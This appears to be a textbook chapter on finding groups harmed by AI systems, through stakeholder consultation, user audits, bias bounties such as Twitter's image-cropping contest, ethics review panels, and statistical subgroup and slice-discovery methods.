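A language model's prediction of what a teacher or pupil would say about an essay scorer is only a guess, so a team may do better to ask teachers and pupils directly. It can consult people before it builds a system, let users test a working version, or offer outsiders a prize for finding faults. Research funders can also require scientists to discuss possible harms with a panel before they receive any money. These arrangements can supply knowledge that a team lacks, but someone has to decide whom to ask, and someone with authority has to act on the answers.

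### Consultation before a system exists

A full consultation starts with a list of the people a planned system could affect. The team invites some of them, asks what they need and what worries them, and changes or abandons the plan in response. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this ideal with what companies do. The researchers first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-two of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to anticipate risks better, and 26 hoped it would give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking mostly about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

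Companies mostly talked to their customers. Typical end users had taken part in 58% of cases. Although 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. At least roughly six in seven respondents whose system affected the public had therefore left it out.

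Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. That test is weak for the general public, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. The low rates of involvement are more informative. These respondents knew that their systems affected outsiders, but a team that doesn't talk to any is unlikely to learn which of them have the most to lose.

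Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing ease of use (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened towards the end. None of the ten had set the system's objective together with users or other affected people. A pupil who tries a finished essay scorer can point out a confusing button, but by then nobody is asking whether software should grade her. The health-cost algorithm went wrong when its makers set its objective, because they chose to predict spending.

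The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 participants came from a platform that pays people to take part in research. Kallina and colleagues used the term "stakeholder involvement" when recruiting, which may have attracted people interested in the topic, so practice among less interested teams may be worse.

### What different people foresee

*Scenario writing* is a cheaper form of consultation in which participants read about a technology and then write a short story about its effects. In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) used this method to compare what three groups of EU residents feared from generative AI in the news. They collected 156 stories of at least 1,000 characters each, then removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that a language model might have written. This left 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators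 such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by information technology workers.

News consumers, content creators and technology workers all wrote about lost jobs, misinformation and a more divided society, which were already common subjects of public debate. Their other concerns differed. News consumers wrote more about mental harm and not knowing what to trust. Content creators described many ways journalism could get worse, and often suggested copyright protection as a remedy. Technology workers were the most likely to propose technical fixes. A few details came from local experience, as when Polish participants connected disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine.

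The task probably produced some of these differences, because each group had to write about a main character in its own role. A news consumer writing about a news consumer will naturally describe what reading news is like. The researchers did not report how many stories in each group raised each harm. They credit technology workers with raising security, but the example they quote, about a hacked radio station, comes from a news consumer.

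No story mentioned the environmental harm of generative AI, which experts had already documented. The instructions had directed the writers' attention to the news, so the omission may be weak evidence of what they knew. Still, Kieslich and colleagues conclude that such stories should supplement expert assessments, not replace them.

The sample is a bigger problem for anyone looking for overlooked groups. Of the 119 participants, 106 were white and 84 had a university degree. A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), had 106 people in the United States write about personal chatbots. It cites surveys in which the people whom AI may harm most, such as those on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, were the least likely to engage with the subject. An online survey that anyone may join will therefore tend to miss them.

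The second study considers harms that only a few writers mention, because these may matter to only part of the population. A product team should do the same, since a single story may be the only warning about an overlooked group.

### Users as auditors

Users of a system begin to find its faults without being asked. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that they are well placed to find them because many harms appear only in particular settings. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), experts who test a system may lack the cultural knowledge to know where to look, or may not anticipate how people will use it. But a user normally sees only a few outputs, and a company can dismiss one bad output as an accident.

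To give users stronger evidence, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel. They tried it on Perspective API, software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Publishers such as the *New York Times* use these scores to help moderate comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".
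2. The tool predicts how the same person would rate a much larger set. To do this, it draws on the ratings that individual annotators gave when Perspective's developers collected training data.
3. The auditor chooses a topic from a menu or creates one from a list of words, and the tool shows where Perspective's scores differ from the auditor's predicted ratings.
4. The auditor picks out examples, explains what is wrong with them and produces a report for the developers.

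An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as some that had received little attention. Perspective missed too much of the veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it flagged slurs too often when marginalised communities had reclaimed them. It also flagged too many comments on sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault, so a moderator who relied on it might have silenced people describing what had happened to them.

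This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can add to a list of harms, because their findings can be compared with earlier expert audits of the same system. The developers may still have thought of these problems, since a company may know of faults that no published audit mentions. Another limitation is that most of the evidence in each report consists of predicted ratings, which may be inaccurate if few of the original annotators shared the auditor's background. This seems most likely for the groups that developers tend to overlook.

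The software is not necessarily wrong when one user disagrees with it. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others thought nobody in their community should use it at all. No setting could satisfy both groups, so the developers would have to choose between them.

User audits often fail because users' reports don't help the people who would have to fix the system. Researchers designed a later platform, WeAudit, with users and industry practitioners to make users' findings easier to act on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that suggest prompts to try, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine many users' findings for the company. This could save a lot of time. But a user who mostly tries the suggested prompts may test for failures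 the model predicted instead of drawing on her own experience, which was the reason for asking her.

The choice of auditors also matters. Companies that want users' views often hire crowd workers. This may not give the most productive results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which educators in Hawai'i helped design auditing tools. A crowd worker in another state may know nothing about Hawaiian classrooms. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a community collects its own evidence about a language model, including what people were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked.

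### Twitter's prize for finding bias

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. A *bias bounty* applies the same idea to unfairness. The company publishes a system and the rules for judging reports, then pays for the best reports. In 2021, after a public embarrassment, Twitter held what it called the first contest of this kind.

In September 2020, Twitter was using an algorithm to crop large photographs for previews. It estimated which part of a picture people would look at first and kept that part. That month, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the algorithm favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts how other users tested it over the following weekend on photographs of people of different races, genders and ages. Twitter said it had tested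 the software before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

The users' experiments were suggestive but crude, since two photographs can differ in lighting, background and expression as well as skin colour. Twitter's researchers then ran a larger comparison of Black and white celebrities, and of men and women, using their pictures. They found an 8% departure from equal treatment in favour of women and a 4% departure in favour of white people. Twitter's own account, reposted by Predictive Analytics World, says the company began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones in May 2021.

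Twitter opened the algorithm to outsiders that summer through its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs security bounties, could enter from 30 July to 6 August. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The table lists four of the winning entries and another outside test of the same algorithm.

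| Entry | What the algorithm favoured | How the entrant tested it |
|---|---|---|
| First prize | Slim, young, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces | Realistic generated faces with different features |
| Elderly and disabled people | People who were neither elderly nor disabled | Photographs from which it cropped people |
| Third prize | Latin script over Arabic script | Memes in two languages |
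| "Most innovative" prize | Emoji with light skin | Emoji in different skin tones |
| Social class | Cheap rooms, but expensive objects | Photographs labelled with household income |

The first-prize entry has the strongest design. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* describes how Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, generated pictures of people and compared which ones the algorithm favored. Generated faces can be much more alike than photographs of two real people, which makes it easier to tell which feature caused a difference in the result. The control isn't perfect, because software that makes a face look younger will probably also make its skin smoother.

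The other entries cover more unusual groups but are harder to judge. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* reproduces Twitter's announcement about elderly and disabled people, and 9to5Mac describes the entries on script and emoji. The algorithm might have passed over Arabic letters because of their shape or contrast, but people who write in Arabic would have their text cropped out whatever the reason. In the test for social class, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* found that the algorithm preferred cheap rooms but expensive objects, so it is hard to say whom this would harm. Constructed tests like these also don't show how often ordinary posts were affected.

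The contest extended the search well beyond Twitter's published comparison of two races and two genders. An entrant could report a problem with Arabic script even if no one at the company had suspected one. Twitter's staff may have thought of some of the reported problems and left them for later, so it is unclear how many they had failed to foresee. Ordinary users had already tried comparing ages in 2020, so at least that idea was not new.

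When a bounty fails, it is usually because the company opened only a system that it didn't mind seeing criticised. Twitter had begun to abandon its cropping algorithm before inviting outsiders to look for faults in it. The findings could help with later products, but they came too late for most people whose pictures the algorithm had already cropped.

According to OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in the public sector, the organisers of Bias Buccaneers, a successor to Twitter's bounty, met with enthusiasm but found it hard to explain what a bias bounty is. Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten bounties, the first with $10,000 in prizes. Its entrants had to build a model to predict whether a prompt would lead a language model to produce factual problems, bias or misdirection. Such a model could help a company sort familiar kinds of failure, but the contest didn't invite strangers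 to name groups that the organisers forgot, which was the most useful feature of Twitter's.

### A panel that researchers must satisfy

Most grant applications give researchers little reason to describe harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders tend to ask about public benefit. An applicant who volunteers a list of dangers may also worry about losing the money. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review changes this incentive in participating programmes by withholding grants until researchers complete its process. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different disciplines comments on the statement and may ask for changes.

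*ESR* (2021) describes the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, a lack of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Few people answered, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%.

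The timing is an advantage over the impact statements that NeurIPS required, because researchers can still change the design. But the survey measures what researchers thought of the process, and people whose university has just funded them may speak well of that process. The survey doesn't show how many harms the panel found that the applicants had missed. Someone could find out by comparing each project's first statement with its final plan and marking which groups the panel had added.

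*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of conferences, also follows research over time. It notes that earlier work on ethics review mostly looked at a single round, and examines what happens to papers with an "ethics flag" when their authors resubmit them. Conferences can produce many flagged papers. The organisers of one conference, ICLR, screened 190 in 2023.

A panel's advice can also be too general to help. Panel members are academics, who may know as little as the applicants about life in a village or a school for recent immigrants. If they write only "consider harm to minority groups", the applicants still have to work out which groups to consider.

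### How can a team invite people it hasn't thought of?

Consultation is circular when a team invites people group by group, because it must already suspect that a group matters before asking anyone from it. The developers of an essay scorer might spend weeks consulting girls, boys and pupils from several ethnic groups, and hear about non-native speakers only if a pupil happened to mention them. The people with the blind spots also tend to choose whom to consult. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and the internal legal team (35%) most often decided how far to involve stakeholders.

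An open call avoids the guest list. Anybody can answer it, and entrants don't have to belong to the group they are worried about. The cost is that the callers choose themselves. Twitter's contest was open to people who heard about it in time, had a free week and could test an algorithm, which excludes most of the elderly and disabled people whom one winning entry concerned. The organisers of an open call must also deal with duplicates and reports they disagree with, as an interviewee warns in Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?*

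The team asks each person who else the system might affect, then talks to the people they name. Zhou and colleagues simulated this referral process with a language model. Asking real people takes longer, but they can refer the team to someone who rarely appears in a model's training data.

The number of interviews grows quickly. If everyone names two new people, four rounds starting from one teacher lead to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 more interviews. People also tend to name people they know, so a chain that starts in a school may never reach a family that avoids the school. Starting several chains in unrelated places would help, though the team still has to choose the places.

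A third possibility is to draw people at random from everyone the system might affect. The formula for independent lists, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, applies here too, but *p* is now the group's share of the population multiplied by the chance that a member mentions the harm. Suppose a group is 1% of the population and each member has a 0.4 chance of mentioning the harm, so *p* is 0.004. A random sample of 119 people, the size of the study of generative AI in the news, would have a 38% chance of including someone who mentions it. The team would need about 575 people to raise this to 90%. Neither scenario-writing study drew a random sample, and people who join online panels probably differ from those who don't. Random selection takes many people to reach small groups, but it does not depend on anyone's contacts or on who has time to enter a contest.

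User audits with IndieLabel avoid only part of the problem. Participants can enter a topic that the developers never considered, but somebody has to recruit them, and they can only compare toxicity scores. Users would have nowhere to report other kinds of harm, such as a comment section that a screen reader can't read aloud.

### Pay, late consultation and ignored findings

Critics object that these arrangements make the public do a company's work. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, argues that user audits and bounties shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the knowledge to build a case, and create a barrier for vulnerable communities. The objection applies especially to contests, because the losers aren't paid for their work.

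The burden on participants doesn't have to be heavy. In three audits that users organised themselves on Twitter, including the one of the cropping algorithm, participants typically contributed a single tweet, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Companies can also pay everyone who takes part. The scenario writers in Europe received £11 each, with a £2 bonus for the best stories. Tools like IndieLabel reduce the skill required. Even with pay and such tools, a user who checks how software handles slurs against her own community still has to spend half an hour reading them.

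Another complaint is that companies can consult people just to say they listened. The late usability tests that Kallina and colleagues describe fit this complaint fairly well, and one of their interviewees reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Kallina and colleagues suggest that the law should require an impact assessment at the start, in which a company records how affected people helped to choose the system's objective. This would make it harder to consult people only about the interface. A company could still choose people who are likely to agree with it, so the record should also include how it found them.

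The most serious objection is that a company may ignore the warnings it hears. The same interviewee had identified significant risks for a vulnerable group, but managers cared only whether bad press would affect their numbers. Nearly half of the ten interviewees said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them.

Public pressure sometimes gets a company to act when an internal report does not. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some audits by users have led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it, as happened with Twitter's cropping algorithm. Michelle Lam, who led the work on IndieLabel, told Stanford HAI that other organisations could host audits when a developer refuses to cooperate, though they would then depend on public pressure. Such pressure works best for failures that are easy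 to show in a picture. A gap in essay grades that appears only when thousands of pupils are compared is much less likely to go viral.

A company can make inaction harder by promising in advance what it will change and by when. Tech Monitor's interviewee recommends this for bounties. Stanford's panel has more leverage, because researchers can't start spending their grant until they have responded to the panel. Few product teams face a similar requirement.

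Even a report that the company ignores has some value. It has a date and names a group, so the company can no longer say that nobody had thought of those people, and outsiders can see that the company knew and chose not to act. A cautious legal department may therefore advise the team not to ask.

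## Searching the data for groups nobody listed

In all the methods described so far, an engineer, a language model or a member of the public has to name a group. A team that has test results can instead use an algorithm to search them for groups with unusually high error rates. The search may find a group that nobody at the company had thought of, but it needs enough data about that group, and the team still decides which traits and errors the search covers.

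### Too many groups and too few people

Suppose the essay-scoring team records five traits of each writer: sex (2 values), age band (4), ethnic group (6), native speaker or not (2), and disabled or not (2). The number of full combinations is

2 × 4 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 192.

The team also cares about broader groups, such as older women of any ethnicity. Each trait then has one more option, "any", so the number of groups is

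(2 + 1)(4 + 1)(6 + 1)(2 + 1)(2 + 1) − 1 = 944.

The subtraction removes the combination of five "anys", which includes everybody. Real audits could involve more combinations. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 full combinations for a plausible European audit with nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before adding age.

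A test set of 10,000 essays has about 52 per full combination, and far fewer for the rare ones. To distinguish an error rate of *p*₁ in one group from *p*₂ in another, a team needs roughly this many people in each:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 if the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For error rates of 10% and 15%,

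*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The team would need about 130,000 essays, each with a trustworthy human grade, to have 680 in every full combination. With 52 per group, it could reliably detect only a huge gap, such as 10% versus 32%. Comparing one small group with everybody else is easier but still takes about 400 people.

Some groups are too small to test. If a system rejects half of all applicants, four rejections out of four happen by chance about 6% of the time, so a group of four can never provide significant evidence at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two clinical prediction models and found that only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough people for an adequate test. The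 largest estimated gap was very uncertain.

Testing many groups also causes false alarms. If the scorer treated everybody alike, testing all 944 groups at the 5% level would still flag about 47 of them. Dividing the 5% by 944 would keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but the team would then need about 2,100 people per group instead of 680.

A less strict approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied it to COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They used records of 6,781 people to examine 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend were rated high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above the average. They limited the expected share of false flags to 10%,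 reasoning that a false flag does less damage than wrongly certifying a system as fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that every flag is false when no group has a real problem. A 10% limit then means up to a 10% chance of flagging anything.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that training methods which penalise every observed gap can reduce accuracy by trying to remove differences that are only chance. It proposes penalising mainly the part of a gap that chance can't explain.

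The team must also decide what to conclude about a group it can't measure well. Suppose the scorer grades 44 of a group's 52 essays correctly, or 85%, and the team requires 90% for every group. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%, by the formula that Himmelreich and colleagues use. Their "optimist" presumes that a system is fair until there is evidence that it isn't and would pass this scorer, while their "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until there is evidence that it's fair and would fail it. Under the optimist's rule, a scorer passes more easily when the team has few essays from a group, so the pessimist's rule seems better suited to finding overlooked groups.

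Statistical modelling can improve estimates for groups with small samples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such methods use patterns across all the groups to estimate performance for each one, so they probably work worst for a group whose problem is unlike any other group's.

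### Groups hidden behind fair averages

A system can treat groups fairly when they are compared on one trait at a time and still fail people who have two traits together. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts only Black men and white women from a population split evenly by race and gender. The system accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects all Black women and white men.

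| Share accepted | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can treat people of a particular race and gender unfairly even when evaluations by race alone and by gender alone find nothing wrong. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without anyone intending it. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) used four real datasets and found that training for fairness on single traits left substantial unfairness towards subgroups.

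Their remedy is to choose a large family of groups in advance and require fairness for all of them. For each group *g*, let α(*g*) be its share of the population and β(*g*) the difference between its acceptance rate and everybody's. The system passes if

α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ for every group *g* in the family,

where γ is a small tolerance. A similar condition covers false positives, such as wrongly rating someone as high-risk.

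The search has to be limited to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe, such as people who share a combination of recorded traits. If it covered every conceivable group, any imperfect system would count as unfair, because the people it misjudged are themselves a group.

Checking such a family of groups one by one soon takes too long. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known learning problem. In outline, the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected traits alone. If it does noticeably better than chance, the rule it learned points to a group the system treats differently. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method is guaranteed to find such a rule every time. But ordinary learning methods often work well on real data, and the researchers used them on a dataset with 18 protected traits.

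Himmelreich and colleagues object to multiplying the gap by the group's size. If γ is 0.01 and Korean speakers are 0.9% of pupils, a system could fail every one of them, pass everybody else and still meet the condition. The rule can also discourage a company from collecting data. A group that is 1% of the test set and has an acceptance rate 70 points below average scores 0.007, which is within the limit. If the company collects enough of that group's essays to raise its share to 2%, the score becomes 0.014 and the same system exceeds the limit.

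Kearns and colleagues include the weight because estimates for tiny groups are too uncertain to enforce fairness on them. This uncertainty justifies withholding judgement about a small group, but it doesn't show that the system treats the group fairly.

### Making predictions right for many groups at once

A related approach both checks predictions and corrects them. Predictions are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They can be calibrated for a broad group but wrong for smaller groups within it. Suppose software predicts whether pupils will pass an exam. Half of the non-native speakers have spoken English since early childhood and will all pass, while the other half have just arrived in the country and will all fail. If the software gives every non-native speaker a 50% chance, its predictions are calibrated for the group as a whole. But a college that admits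 only pupils with a predicted chance above 60% would reject every non-native speaker, including the half who would have passed.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore propose *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in a large family. For a group *S* and a predicted probability *v*, let *S*ᵥ be the members of *S* who receive the prediction *v*. The predictions are calibrated for *S*, within a tolerance α, if the average true probability in each *S*ᵥ is within α of *v*. (The full definition lets the rule ignore a fraction α of the group.) They are multicalibrated if this holds for every *S* in the family. The basic procedure is simple:

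1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, such as 50%.
2. Within each group, collect the people who have nearly the same prediction, and compare it with how often the event happened to them.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

The procedure has to end, because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities and they can't get closer forever. Small groups are a much greater obstacle than a large number of groups. The amount of data that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling that number adds little, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the amount by about 2.8.

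Applying the method to an existing model reduces its accuracy almost not at all, and large corrections make the model more accurate. This gives companies a commercial reason to use it. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a version that Meta has used in hundreds of models. They argue that earlier versions attracted little interest from industry partly because engineers struggled to define the groups. With MCGrad, an engineer lists features such as age and country instead of defining groups such as "adults in the US". The software uses small decision trees to find combinations of these features for which the predictions are too high or too low, then corrects those predictions. It stops when results on held-back data no longer improve.

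On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst miscalibration across a large set of automatically generated groups by 56% on average. In live tests at Meta, it outperformed an older correction method on 24 of 27 models. The live tests measured overall performance, so they don't show which groups benefited. MCGrad also produces a corrected predictor but no readable list of groups, so a team could fix an unfairness without learning that it existed, and then fail to foresee it in its next product.

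### Letting the errors form the groups

Kearns and colleagues' audit and MCGrad both need data columns from which to build groups. *Slice discovery* tries to find groups without them. A "slice" is a set of examples with something in common, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that such tools exist because it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter. Most of them work roughly as follows:

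1. The team runs its system on examples with known correct answers and marks the errors.
2. Software converts each example into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar examples have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for clusters of similar examples with many errors.
4. A person looks at each cluster and describes what the examples share.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the aim as finding a slice that is as coherent as possible and whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount.

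Clustering the essays given to an automated scorer could reveal a group that nobody had listed. Korean has no equivalent of "the" and "a", and Korean speakers learning English often leave them out. An algorithm might put essays that lack these words in one cluster even if nobody had recorded the writers' first language. But somebody would still have to recognise what the cluster means, and an engineer might assume the pupils were careless if no language teacher was there to identify them as Korean speakers.

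In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such clusters. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs, then showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs with the model's failures marked. Some sets came from two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of failures. For each set, the students described a kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

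The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs in the set that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
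| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over randomly chosen failures could be due to chance. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and the students had no easy way to tell which. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two tools.

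The tools can point to a problem that doesn't exist because they select failures. A cluster might contain 20 badly graded essays about cooking, even though the scorer handles hundreds of other cooking essays well. A team that trusted the cluster would waste time trying to fix how the scorer grades cooking essays.

The students also interpreted the same photographs differently. Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets the tools produced. A team could use this disagreement by having several people with different backgrounds describe each cluster, then testing every description.

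Johnson and colleagues could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because they found too few matching photographs for the rest. The figures therefore provide little evidence about rare groups, the ones a team is most likely to overlook. Recognising broccoli on pizza is also much easier than recognising a dialect or a sign of caste.

### Newer tools and machine-written names

Interactive tools let people question the results of a search. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists use one on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. In one task, participants looked for passengers whose satisfaction a model predicted wrongly. Eight noticed that many of these passengers were not in the airline's loyalty programme, a trait few fairness checklists would include. In another task, four participants had expected flight delays to be a major cause of dissatisfaction, but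 delays rarely appeared in the results.

A search like this can find groups beyond those a team already suspects. One expert whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed beforehand had worked with thousands of diagnosis codes, and their team had chosen the ones already known to show disparities. But five of the 13 study participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations, and the study did not score whether participants' conclusions were true. Divisi reduces the risk of chance findings by searching one part of the data and evaluating the results on another.

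Some results are hard to interpret. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives an example from a test of language models on long texts, where a search tool found a slice with a 93% error rate. The slice combined a fairly short text, a question that shared many words with the text, and few names. The paper treats such slices as unconfirmed candidates and warns that finding a slice defined by many features does not show that each feature explains the errors.

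Software can also write the descriptions, though Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which these were often nonsensical. Current language models write much more fluently, but the problem the students had remains, because a sensible description can fit every example in a cluster and still be wrong about the group.

Many evaluations of newer tools don't address this. *DEXTER* (2025) finds words that a vision model associates with a category and uses them to pick out slices. It did well at identifying blond men in a set of celebrity photographs, a group researchers already knew was rare in that data. *CB-SLICE* (2026) acknowledges that the true slices needed to score a tool are unavailable in practice. All four participants in a user study for *HiBug2* (2025) preferred it to its predecessor, but their preference doesn't show that it led them to more real failures.

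People can check the clusters as the software forms them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied a system that detects toxic comments. An annotator judges whether selected errors belong to the same pattern, or slice, and the software concentrates on the cases where its predictions are least certain. On several slices, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels, which could save a lot of work. But people had defined those slices beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that an annotator would recognise an unfamiliar group.

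A team is safest treating every description as a guess and testing it on all the examples that fit it, including those the system got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for collecting such examples. For the essay scorer, the team would gather essays by Korean speakers and run an ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

### What a search cannot find

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of fairness. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that a clean result can mean that no disparity exists, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. They demonstrated the problem with invented patient data in which they knew the cause of every disparity. One part of their audit identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns to examine, it identified the cause in none of 48, and nothing in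 its output indicated a failure.

Some traits leave no usable trace in the data. An essay may show that its writer is still learning English, but it will seldom show the writer's caste. If the scorer's errors correlate with a trait that the team did not record and cannot infer, the search will at best find scattered errors with no visible pattern.

Clustering can't find people who are missing from the data. If schools with few computers never submit essays, the test set contains no errors for their pupils. A bank testing a model that predicts repayment has a similar problem, because it has repayment records only for people who received loans.

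Every search for errors also depends on the answers it treats as correct, and it can miss unfairness in them. If human markers give Korean speakers unfairly low grades and the scorer reproduces those grades exactly, its measured error rate for them is zero. The health-cost algorithm would have passed such a search for much the same reason. Multicalibration has this weakness too, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address unfair data.

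Representational harms, such as demeaning feedback on an essay, often don't raise any error rate because there is no correct answer to compare the output with. A team could ask people to rate how respectful the feedback is and then search the ratings, but it would first have to suspect that the feedback might be disrespectful. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly searched language-model responses that already had safety labels. Their tool found that prompts about money laundering and cyber-attacks often led to unsafe responses, but it could not have found a kind of harm that the labels left out.

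### The team's choices

Even a search over thousands of groups depends on a few human decisions. MCGrad builds groups only from the features that an engineer gives it, so if the engineer leaves out first language, the search could miss the same people that a short checklist would. How the team divides a trait such as age also matters. If the scorer works badly for writers over 75, an age band that starts at 60 may include enough younger writers to hide the problem.

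Tools also let users exclude groups. In *meval* (2025), users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of traits to combine. These limits reduce noise and make the results readable. But with a minimum of 100 essays per group, the team in the opening example would skip most of its 192 full combinations. It should record that it did not test them.

The type of error the team searches for matters just as much. Suppose the scorer misgrades 10% of essays by native speakers and 10% by Korean speakers. Half the native speakers' wrong grades are too high and half are too low, while all the Korean speakers' wrong grades are too low. A search for high error rates would find no difference between the groups. The team would have to search for grades that are too low, and it will do that only if somebody has thought about how a wrong grade can harm a pupil.
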